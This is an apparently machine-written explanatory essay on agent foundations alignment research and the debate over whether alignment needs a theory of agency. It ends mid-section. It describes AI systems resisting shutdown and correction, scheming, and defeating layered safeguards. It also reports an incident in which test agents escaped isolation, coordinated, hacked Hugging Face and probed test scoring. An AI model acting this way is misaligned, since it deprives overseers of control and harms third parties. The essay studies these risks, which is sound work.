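# Agent foundations and its alternatives: which foundations alignment theory should build on

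## What agent foundations is and what the dispute is about

Agent foundations is a line of AI alignment research that seeks a mathematical account of agency, meaning what it is to hold beliefs, make plans, choose between actions and modify oneself, whatever a system's hardware or training method. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its practitioners hope it will let people reason about a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, before anyone builds one. Nobody has yet produced such a theory, but Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the field, names two precedents for it in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023): Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how bodies move, and the Church–Turing thesis, which made clear what computers can and cannot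 do in principle.

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably do what people actually want, including in situations that no programmer foresaw. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides it into getting an agent to pursue the goals its designers give it, specifying goals that are worth pursuing, and keeping the agent cooperative while the designers fix their mistakes. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. Tests offer limited reassurance because a strong search process can pass them in ways that nobody thought to exclude. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm tasked with making an oscillator turned the tracks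 of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

### The ideal agent

Most of the formal work starts from an idealised agent that decision theorists and economists also use. *Ground of Agency/Mindness*, an online essay that later questions this idealisation, describes the agent as having three parts: beliefs, in the form of probabilities; a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world could turn out; and a decision rule, which fixes what counts as maximising utility given those beliefs. The agent's time and memory are usually unlimited.

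A driver must choose between a mountain road and a valley road. She puts the chance of ice on the mountain at 20%. A clear run over the mountain has a utility of 10 for her, getting stuck on the ice has a utility of −20, and the valley road has a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Her rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each road, and take the road with the larger total. The mountain comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so she takes the valley. If a new forecast lowers the chance of ice to 10%, the mountain comes to 9 − 2 = 7 and she changes her mind. The switch happens at a probability of 2/15, or about 13%. Anyone who knows her probabilities, utilities and rule can predict her choice without knowing anything else about her.

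The decision rule seems to make no difference here, because her choice has no bearing on the ice. It matters when the world contains something that tracks the agent's choice, such as a good predictor or a copy of the agent. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for. Updateless decision theory picks a whole policy from the standpoint the agent had before it observed anything. These rules can recommend different actions to agents with the same beliefs and utilities.

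The most ambitious ideal agent is AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its observations so far, each represented as a program. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler environments count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in all computable environments. However, AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine could run it.

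### MIRI's agenda

MIRI announced its programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), along with six supporting papers. In 2016 it gave the overview its "Agent Foundations" title to distinguish the programme from a parallel agenda closer to machine learning. MIRI wanted to state precisely the problem that a smart agent solves, in a way that would explain why practical shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein compare this with chess. Nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without first understanding the game in terms of trees and backtracking.

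One of the main problems on the agenda is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from the things one already knows. For example, a ball dropped into a chute at the top of a box might pass through an elaborate chain of ramps and levers before coming out of one of two chutes at the bottom. Standard probability theory can handle a reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box. But it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of their beliefs, so anyone who knows the machine must also know where the ball will come out. Real reasoners can have the full blueprint and still be unsure, because working through it takes too long. Researchers want to know what good probabilities look like for such reasoners.

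Decision theory is on the agenda because of cases like a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that reasons causally treats the copy's move as fixed, so it calculates that defecting gains it a point either way. It defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. But the two programs must act alike, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. The agent should take this into account, but Soares and Fallenstein could not find a general method for doing so. They ask what should happen if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

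The agenda also covers reasoning about successors, called "Vingean reflection" after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that improves itself, or builds a better agent, has to judge something smarter than itself. It has to do this on general grounds, because if it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. The natural argument for trusting the successor would be that it reasons much as the agent does, and that the agent's own reasoning is sound. In formal logic this argument leads to inconsistency, for reasons that go back to Gödel's proof that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

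These topics, together with realistic world-models, make up what MIRI called "highly reliable agent designs". The 2014 document also covers tolerating programmers' errors and specifying values. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a short note on terminology, suggests that some people use "agent foundations" to mean only highly reliable agent designs, probably because MIRI spent most of its effort on those.

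### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) began a series of posts, published in full as *Embedded Agency* (2019), that recast the agenda around the puzzle of how to understand an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The series contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sits outside the game, sends in button presses, sees pixels, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but there is no comparable theory of Emmy, whose position any real AI system shares. Demski and Garrabrant split the puzzle into four problems, which they regard as entangled.

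In agent foundations, decision theory is about how to choose when one's own choice is just another fact about the world. A correctly programmed agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill may take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. Suppose the agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $5 if it finds one. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5, so "the agent takes the $10" is false. In logic, a false premise implies anything, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. This means that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem turns this circular reasoning into a real proof, which an agent with enough time will find.

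Embedded world-models are models of a world that is too big to fit inside the modeller and that also contains the modeller. Because the modeller is part of the world, its model can affect what it describes. For example, no map of an unfinished road can be right if the construction crew will see the map and deliberately build the road differently.

Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more capable successor to serve its creator's aims. A monarch arranging his succession faces a human version of this problem, because he hands all his power to someone whose later conduct he cannot check.

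The remaining problem, subsystem alignment, is to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent might then propose plans that make money but destroy the world. Sub-agents can also arise by accident when an agent searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain other agents.

Demski and Garrabrant describe this as largely a reworking of the 2014 agenda. Logical uncertainty now falls under world-models, while Vingean reflection and corrigibility (an AI letting its makers correct it) fall under delegation. Subsystem alignment had no heading of its own in 2014.

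### A narrow and a broad sense

The term "agent foundations" is used in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means the research directions in MIRI's agenda document. In the broad sense, it means any research that aims at a foundational understanding of agency. A user of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this research appears, drew this distinction in 2020 after posting the question *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*. The user had believed that MIRI had given up on its main approach. After a comment about MIRI's continuing work, the user explained that the question was about the broad sense and changed its wording to "understanding agency".

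The answers in the thread show how much the two senses differ. One suggestion was to work out a theory of how neural networks function. Another was to build up from very simple optimising systems, such as viruses and cells, whereas MIRI had started with perfect agents and tried to make them more realistic. Both would count as foundational work on agency, but neither is on MIRI's list. The same is true of *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a university working paper that calls for a preliminary account of what it is to be an agent in biological, social, abstract and artificial cases. LessWrong users have also come to use the term more broadly. The page for the forum's *Agent Foundations* tag lists work on Löb's theorem alongside a post on whether the invisible hand of the market is an agent.

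If the mathematics of ideal agents turned out to be a dead end, that would be bad news for agent foundations in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it would be a reason to try something else. A person can also study agency in either sense without wanting to build agents, much as one can study fire to prevent it.

### Three claims

The dispute involves three claims. The first is that alignment requires a theory of agency, because without one nobody could be justifiably confident that a superintelligent system is safe. The second is that such a theory is possible and that people can find it soon enough to use it. The third is that foundational effort should go mainly to this search rather than to other basic research.

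Different evidence bears on each of these claims. A run of disappointing theorems would count against attainability but wouldn't affect need. A demonstration that ordinary testing can be trusted for very capable systems would undercut need, however well the mathematics was going. Concentration could fail even if the other two claims were true, because it depends on what else researchers could be doing and how much time they have.

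MIRI's history illustrates how a theory could be needed but not attainable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, notes that the institute moved away from agent foundations after becoming "increasingly pessimistic" that it would yield significant results in time. That pessimism was about timing and does not imply that the theory was unnecessary. MIRI has since turned to telling the public that nobody is prepared to build superintelligence safely.

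Others agree that agent foundations work is needed but don't think effort should be concentrated on it, at least when the alternatives include work outside research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces a group that includes Demski and Garrabrant, at an organisation that aims to automate alignment research. He writes that people must fundamentally change how they understand minds before they can build superintelligent systems that do not cause extinction. He also thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks efforts to delay it above technical safety work in general. Altair similarly would assign one additional person to slowing AI down, but works on theory himself because he has a comparative advantage in it.

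Neither of them argues that some other kind of basic research deserves more effort. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype*, a forum essay whose title states its main doubt, makes that narrower argument. The essay still lists embedded agency among the "foundations of intelligent systems", along with the study of how training shapes a network's values and the science of deep learning, which looks for general laws of how neural networks learn. Someone who accepts that list could think foundations are essential and still see no reason to focus mainly on the theory of agents.

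Someone convinced by a plan to build non-agentic AI might also expect a full theory of ideal agents to arrive one day but see no need to wait for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, "Scientist AI", with two components: a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are ideally Bayesian. In terms of the triple, the design keeps the beliefs and drops the goals. But the plan still raises a question about agency in the broad sense, because being sure that a system has no goals requires knowing what it means to have a goal.

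Someone could also accept concentration without the other two. They might think that alignment could succeed without a theory of agency and that the search for one will probably fail, but that every other line of basic research is even less promising. On that view, the theory of agents still deserves most of the foundational effort.

Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the field, is sceptical of strong claims that a theory of agency is needed and that it is attainable. His paper *We are confused about agency* (2026) examines its title phrase, which colleagues often use to argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is done. He puts about 65% probability on "confused" being the wrong description. Agency may be more like biological life, which has some unifying principles and many separate mechanisms. He does not expect a very clean theory of agents with limited resources, and thinks it unclear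 whether safety would require one. Several commenters disagreed with him at length. Wyeth would still continue the research, but would direct most of it at particular confusions that bear on safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably accept correction from another. He thinks the right number of people working directly on the general question "is not zero".

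## The argument that alignment needs a theory of agency

Several people, most of them connected with MIRI, have argued that nobody can safely build a superintelligence without a theory of agency. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but their reasons fit together as five premises:

1. A superintelligence will act in conditions that nobody can test beforehand.
2. Failure in those conditions may be irreversible.
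3. Methods that people found by trial and error give no reason to expect success outside the range in which people tested them.
4. Only a theory can give such a reason.
5. The theory must be about agency.

### The rocket analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defended this kind of research in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. Its characters live in a world where people learned to fly by trial and error and never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and correcting course on the way. Beth, a researcher, answers that nobody knows what a path from the Earth to the Moon looks like. She says it may not involve pointing at the Moon, and that steering fins may stop working high up, so a pilot might be unable to correct a bad course. An earlier essay version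 on the Future of Life Institute's site treats reaching escape velocity, choosing a landing site and plotting the path as separate jobs, and describes the path as MIRI's concern.

Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so that it keeps circling the planet. Newton's mechanics gives the required speed in one line of algebra. A ball moving at speed v in a circle of radius R accelerates inwards at v²/R, and gravity near the ground supplies an acceleration of g, so v = √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. Beth knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, but she worries that her colleagues can't solve this problem, because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy. The cannonball problem represents MIRI's work on agents that build successors, and calculus, which Beth's colleagues are slowly inventing, represents a theory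 of logical uncertainty.

Beth hopes to prove something about rockets in a vacuum and then add steering jets to cope with real conditions, rather than prove that a real rocket will arrive. She puts the present chance of success at roughly 0%, and would give even a very solid design only about 85% under the best conditions.

Readers side with Beth because they already know that spaceflight needs Newtonian mechanics. They have no such knowledge about alignment, so the dialogue explains MIRI's choice of problems better than it justifies it. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that Newtonian mechanics would help a first Moon mission, but points out that the mission would also have to solve many other problems. The dialogue also leaves out the danger, because Alfonso can build another rocket if his first one misses.

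### The sharp left turn

AI resembles rocketry only if something changes as systems become more capable, just as the air runs out as a rocket climbs. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts such a change, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will extend to fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment will not.

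His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and a sex drive, which led them to pass on their genes. Their descendants eventually became able to reason about reproduction, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they even invented condoms. The drives had matched evolution's "goal" only in the conditions in which they evolved.

Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities increase rapidly. Their learned habit of avoiding wishful thinking carries over to new domains because it helps with any task, but their learned acceptance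 of shutdown does not, because being shut down gets in the way of almost any task.

According to Soares, the difference arises because good reasoning is an "attractor". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and a system that has learned some of them tends to learn the rest. But these lessons don't determine what the system uses its reasoning for. A chess player with false beliefs about the board loses games, which gives her a reason to revise those beliefs. If her aim is to lose, however, understanding the board better gives her no reason to change that aim.

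This explains why abilities and goals could diverge, but it doesn't establish that they will do so abruptly or that training cannot prevent it. Soares lists some replies he often hears, that natural selection was an unintelligent designer, that humans were not so far above the evolutionary trend, and that culture explains most of their advantage, but he chooses not to argue the point further in the essay. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviews the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. He ends up mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much the AI learns on its own and how much people supervise it. Supervisors can supply the correction that the world does not, but only while they can still judge what the AI is doing.

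Soares admits that most of the early warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, so sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems passing certain capability milestones without a left turn, though he can't say in advance which milestones. This makes the hypothesis hard to test. Systems have become far more capable since 2022. According to the launch post of Resolution, the organisation that Gillen's team has joined, frontier models recently settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Somebody who expected a sharp turn well before this level of capability should now be less confident, but Soares never said at what level he expected one.

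### Whether people could correct mistakes as they go

A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that if progress is gradual, each new system faces conditions only slightly different from those its predecessor faced. Developers can see what went wrong and fix the training, gaining experience with each generation of models and never having to take a very large leap. The commenter makes an exception for AI that improves itself without human involvement, which could undermine the argument. Byrnes replies, in what he admits is an uncharitable paraphrase, that the commenter is saying no sharp left turn has happened yet and so none ever will.

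*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives a different reason to expect a gradual path. It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, will not arrive at a single moment, and that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the wide deployment of powerful agents. If so, people will be using such systems and finding their faults throughout the transition.

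Gradual progress weakens the first premise but does not remove it. Even if abilities grow smoothly, a system that could really take control from its developers has an option that weaker systems lacked. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but the test is informative only if the system cannot tell that it is fake, and better systems are harder to fool. So at least one important condition might remain untested.

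Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on learning theory and later helped found Resolution, gives a version of the argument that does not depend on a sudden jump. He was commenting on *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (Davidmanheim, 2023), which argues that researchers had been too quick to dismiss foundational work. Murfet describes alignment as a series of waves, where success in each one "merely buys you the chance to solve the next". The first is getting chatbots not to say offensive things. People can make out one or two more, but nobody knows how many there are, and ordinary intuition probably won't help much after the early ones. He compares this with physics, where intuition failed at small scales and physicists had to rely on abstract mathematics. He suggests that agent foundations may be one of the few sources of intuition about the later waves.

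The comparison with physics is helpful, but it also counts against the argument. Quantum mechanics grew out of measurements that older physics could not explain, such as the colours of light that hot gases give off. Physicists could do experiments at the new scale while they looked for the theory, whereas agent foundations has few experiments of any kind. In the comment, Murfet also concludes only that it would be foolish to put everything into the first three waves. That is a reason for some people to work on theory, but it leaves open whether the early waves should get most of the effort.

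The second premise, about irreversibility, faces a more basic objection. A commenter under *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* knows of nothing in history that had to be perfect the first time, and says that pointing out cases where people chose to iterate does not show that AI is different. The lack of precedents should not count for much, because nobody would be around to cite a failure that had ended civilisation. The premise is also only that some of the many possible failures would be irreversible, not that AI must be perfect the first time. Soares thinks people probably have to master general intelligence before they have worked with it for long, because otherwise they would be likely to kill themselves by accident within a few years.

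Whether a failure is irreversible also depends on what people let the AI do. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is part of a series describing a path to increasingly powerful AI that relies on controlling both the motivations and the options of each system. An AI with bad motivations and few options can cause a setback but probably not a catastrophe. This gives developers some chances to learn from failure, as long as their restrictions hold. It is also impossible to fully test whether the restrictions will hold against a much smarter system.

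These replies make the danger less certain, but a substantial part of it remains. The argument for theory holds even if the first failure is not fatal, as long as there is a serious chance that people will at some point depend on a system in circumstances where they can neither rehearse beforehand nor recover from a failure.

### What trial and error can support

Gillen contends that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about unseen scenarios and base design decisions on that reasoning, but that AI developers lack this basic ability. His announcement gives no examples, but structural engineering is one, since an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before it is built. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how a trained model will act under the conditions Gillen has in mind, after it has learned for a long time on its own, modified itself and dealt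 with other AIs.

Engineering has not always worked this way, and one of the clearest counterexamples comes from Wentworth, who is on Gillen's side of the debate. *Why Agent Foundations* (2022) notes that the one-time pad, a method of encryption, was intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it. The sender turns each letter into a number m from 0 to 25, adds a random key number k, and sends the remainder c after dividing by 26. For any c, every possible m matches exactly one k, and all the keys are equally likely, so an eavesdropper who sees c learns nothing about m. People used the method for decades before Claude Shannon formally proved it secure in the 1940s.

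But the same example also shows the risk when people rely on a method they only partly understand. If a clerk uses one key for two messages, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded message from the other. Since (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂, the key cancels out, leaving the difference between the original messages, which a codebreaker can attack. A clerk who knew only that the system worked might not realise that its security depended on using a new key for each message. Wentworth says that people repeatedly got encryption wrong by accident, often with disastrous results, because it is generally not obvious which parts of a working system are essential.

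For the Moon landing, the theory came first. Newton published his mechanics in 1687, and the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded in 1969. Engineers needed the theory to plot the route, because the astronauts could not have worked it out by trial and error. They also needed the earlier missions, which rehearsed most of the flight, to find out whether the machinery worked.

So trial and error can lead to methods that keep working in new conditions, but it is hard to know in advance that a method will. Cryptographers could learn from broken ciphers because they survived the failures and went on to invent better ciphers. For AI, the third premise is too strong if it means that past success is no evidence at all. A more plausible reading is that past success does not show where a method will stop working.

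Byrnes accepts a version of this distinction in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks the friendly behaviour of current language models is some evidence that they are not secretly scheming, because they first pick it up by learning to predict text that people wrote. When people behave nicely in text, they usually aren't preparing to betray someone, so a model that imitates them learns ordinary niceness. Developers then reward good behaviour. This removes rudeness and nonsense, but it cannot separate niceness that will last from niceness that will end at the first good opportunity, because the two look the same.

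A later stage of training rewards success on tasks such as mathematics problems, however the model achieves it, and Byrnes suspects that this makes scheming more likely. For now, he thinks most of a model's ability still comes from imitation. In an example with partly made-up numbers, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after all further training. In orders of magnitude, almost all the improvement comes from learning to predict text. But Byrnes expects future AI to learn mainly from rewards, as he thinks brains do, and then the reassurance would disappear. His forecast may be wrong, but his reasoning shows that judging whether good behaviour will continue requires finding out what causes it and whether that cause will still be present.

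In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

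The incident supports the weaker form of the third premise. The developers' assumptions about isolation failed, and they could infer little about hundreds of agents working together from what they knew about agents working alone. The pseudonymous forum user Noosphere89 thinks OpenAI's trouble that year shows more broadly that models can now have goals that extend beyond the task at hand (*Noosphere89's Shortform*). That is one commenter's interpretation, and METR's finding about the scoring would also fit a narrower goal of doing well on the test.

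The break-in should not be counted as a sharp left turn, because nobody reported a sudden leap in the agents' abilities. The agents were also in a test that called for hacking, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about ordinary work. Nor does the incident show that only theory could have helped, since monitoring the agents' written reasoning is an ordinary engineering fix. Noosphere89 notes that nobody was monitoring it at the time, and that it was later a great help in understanding how deep the problem went. People could investigate the break-in and respond to it because it was recoverable, a condition that may not last according to the second premise.

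### What counts as a theory

Wentworth's case for theory starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to maximise it. In his story, Soviet planners reward a nail factory for the number of nails and get huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, then reward weight instead and get a few lumps of steel. An AI trained to produce outcomes that people label "good" has the same problem, because it will find outcomes that look good to the labellers. Training may also give it a goal that matches the labels only in familiar settings.

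Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure is imperfect and that Goodhart's law always applies. He imagines engineers who try to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by making sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary can still get information out. For example, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation is zero, because E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0, but anyone who picks up Y knows whether X is 0.

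The engineers should have asked for zero mutual information, which is a measure of how much one signal reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

In the example, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so it detects the leak. When it is zero, X and Y are independent, and no method can learn anything about X from Y. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up this well under optimization pressure a "True Name". He thinks alignment needs True Names for its central concepts.

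A True Name does not have to be exact, as a comment under Wentworth's post shows. Let u be what people value and p a substitute that is never off by more than ε. If an AI picks the option a that maximises p, and b is the option that is best according to u, then u(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε. If p is off by at most 1 point on every option, the AI's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best one, however hard it optimises. But the bound must hold for every option, including those that nobody has thought of. Tests can establish that p is close to u on the options that people tried, but a strong optimiser will search beyond them.

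This is the best argument for the fourth premise, but how convincing the premise is depends on what "theory" means. If any sound explanation of why a method works counts as a theory, including Byrnes's theorem-free account of why current models are nice, the premise is hard to deny. If a theory has to be mathematical and as robust as mutual information, the premise is much more doubtful, because engineers often rely on rougher explanations together with safety margins and backups.

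MIRI's writers do not ask for certainty. Soares calls the search for provable safety guarantees "silly", and is happy to call an AGI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Proofs also depend on assumptions that need checking. For example, zero mutual information protects the radio channel, but an adversary might listen to the device's fan or bribe an engineer. Resolution is trying to prove that certain training methods lead to acceptably safe behaviour given enough data and training time. It does not aim to prove this for real neural networks, and it says that experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof. But it believes that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide enough confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence.

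*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* favours defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that each can catch failures the others miss. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, independently of one another, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. That figure no longer holds if the misses have a common cause. An AI that is trying to escape will search for a plan that defeats every safeguard at once, and in the worst case three safeguards are no better than one. Relying on defence in depth therefore requires a reason to expect that the safeguards will fail independently against an opponent smarter than any they have faced.

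A different response is to keep optimisation within the range that people can test. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts from the observation that training never produces exactly the objective that developers specify, and that developers never specify exactly what they want. Without a mathematical account of these gaps, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will make them disastrous. The paper's premises are close to Wentworth's, but its immediate recommendation is that developers accept a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The argument for theory is similarly conditional, since it applies to anyone who intends to build a superintelligence but has little relevance to someone who is willing to wait.

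### Why the theory would have to be about agency

Wentworth introduces agency only after his first four premises, by asking which concepts would fix the two faults in a plan that trains AI on human labels. One fault is that outcomes may only look good, and fixing it would require a robust formulation of human values, of something that points to them, or of a substitute such as corrigibility. The other is that the AI may learn the wrong goal. People would need to know what goals and optimisers are mathematically so that they could inspect the system for them. He reports that people who work on either problem soon end up studying world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness.

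This route assumes that a dangerous system will contain something that can properly be called a goal. If a network is closer to a large collection of habits, a search for its goal might find nothing while the habits still cause harm. So the fifth premise needs evidence about what powerful AI will be like, and the argument from untestable conditions does not provide it.

*Agents are dangerous* argues that many processes optimise something, but an agent that searches for plans with a general-purpose method can optimise anything its model of the world covers. The essay adds that becoming more like an ideal agent is useful for almost any purpose, so agents have a reason to do so. *Two Graphs for why Agent Foundations is Important (according to me)* similarly describes agency as a self-reinforcing process, in which a planner makes plans to become a better planner. If many different systems develop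 towards the same end point, a theory of that end point would apply to all of them, however they began. The author describes these reasons as high-level and admits that they lack rigour. The reasons also concern where agents are heading more than how close a real system will get.

Some researchers doubt that the most useful AI has to be an agent. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* argues that thinking can be largely separated from wanting, and that people working with non-agentic systems could compete with superhuman agents. Even if this is possible, other developers may still build agents, and somebody would have to understand them. The fifth premise is therefore stronger as a claim about the worst dangers than about AI in general.

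Resolution's plans are consistent with much of the argument but not its last step. The organisation wants principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in testing will carry over to situations that nobody controls, which is close to the requirement in the fourth premise. But it is dividing its work among several areas, including ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, theories of learning and methods for estimating rare failures. It lists agent foundations as one item under game theory. Resolution also says that a very complete theory of deep learning would make certain alignment problems trivial, so a science of how networks learn might meet part of the same need.

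The rocket analogy supports this wider reading too. Newton's mechanics solved the problem of aiming cannonballs, but it is a theory of mass and force that applies equally well to falling stones and planets. Someone who insisted in 1660 on a general theory of aiming would have been right that gunners needed a theory but wrong about its central concept. Alignment researchers could be in the same position with agency. If so, the search for a theory of agents could fail completely without weakening the reasons for wanting a theory.

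## Whether intelligence can be put into a simple formal theory

A theory of agency may be impossible even if alignment needs one. Short equations describe some parts of the world, but nobody has found equations like that for others. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence to be found. He doubted this view, and said that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to that doubt. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the resulting debate, has "something like" in its title because the participants also disagree about what the disagreement is.

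### Momentum and fitness

Ngo explains the view by comparing two scientific concepts. Momentum has an exact equation, p = mv, and physicists can prove things about it. If a 2 kg lump moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1 kg lump at rest and sticks to it, the total momentum is still 6 kg m/s, so the combined lump moves at 2 metres per second, whether the lumps are clay or dough.

Evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Biologists need the concept, but they cannot calculate an organism's fitness from a short list of its traits. A dark moth is hard for birds to see on a sooty tree and easy to see on a clean one, so even the value of its colour depends on where it lives. Ngo thinks that even after further research, a full account of fitness would have to describe the organism's genes, body and surroundings.

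A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum. Ngo says such a person will also find it natural to think there is one ideal decision theory, that a body of evidence justifies one particular degree of confidence, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo doesn't count AIXI as the simple theory realists hope for, because it works by brute force and describes intelligence only in the way that physics describes biology.

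Ngo did not claim that all these ideas were false. The history of science made him optimistic about mathematics in general, but less so about intelligence, because every known example is messy, including human brains, animal brains and neural networks. He granted that human intelligence works in many areas it did not evolve for, which is some evidence for realism. But animals can also do well in places they did not evolve for, as rabbits did when settlers brought them to Australia, and this does not make their fitness any easier to calculate.

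### The limit of very high intelligence

Ngo later decided he had put the question badly. By 2020 he thought the core disagreement was about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about by studying the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. A person could believe that intelligence follows laws and still deny that "perfect rationality" means anything.

Ngo illustrates this with electricity. Physicists started with circuits they could measure, and worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that a current was a flow of electrons. He doubts that anyone would have discovered evolution by starting with a perfectly fit organism that lived forever and had infinitely many children. Fitness is a useful way to compare real animals, but he thinks the concept stops making sense at that extreme, and that the concept of intelligence may too.

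Some limits are good guides to ordinary cases and others are not. The molecules of an ideal gas take up no space and do not attract one another, yet the ideal gas law predicts the pressure of the air in a room to well within 1%. Limits are less helpful in choosing how to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows. The school method takes about n³ steps, and cleverer methods take about n<sup>2.4</sup>, so a cleverer method must be faster for large enough tables. But if, hypothetically, each of its steps took a million times as long, it would be faster only when n<sup>0.6</sup> is greater than 10⁶, which means more than 10¹⁰ rows. No computer could store a table that large, so a programmer who studied only the limit would always choose the slower method.

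Demski replied that MIRI's research was already about limited reasoners, and pointed to its work on logical uncertainty and embedded agency. He admitted that the approach starts with idealised rationality and tries to "drag it down to Earth", and that some of the results still assume vast or even infinite computing power. Ngo thought this would make little progress if the starting point was incoherent. Demski answered that people already find probability theory and expected value very useful, though these are idealisations too. That is true, but early probability theorists could check their work with dice and cards, and researchers have no comparable way to check a theory of superintelligence.

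### Whether the research depends on realism

Demski also called Ngo's description a straw man. He said that he was closer to thinking rationality is like fitness, and that becoming a firm anti-realist would hardly change how important he considered MIRI's kind of research. The theory of evolution explains why animals have so much in common, even though nobody can write down a rabbit's fitness function. Demski wants to find whatever explains agency in the same way.

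The AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that evolutionary theory contains exact mathematics as well. One example is the Price equation. When offspring take exactly after their parents, it gives the change in the average value of a trait z over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

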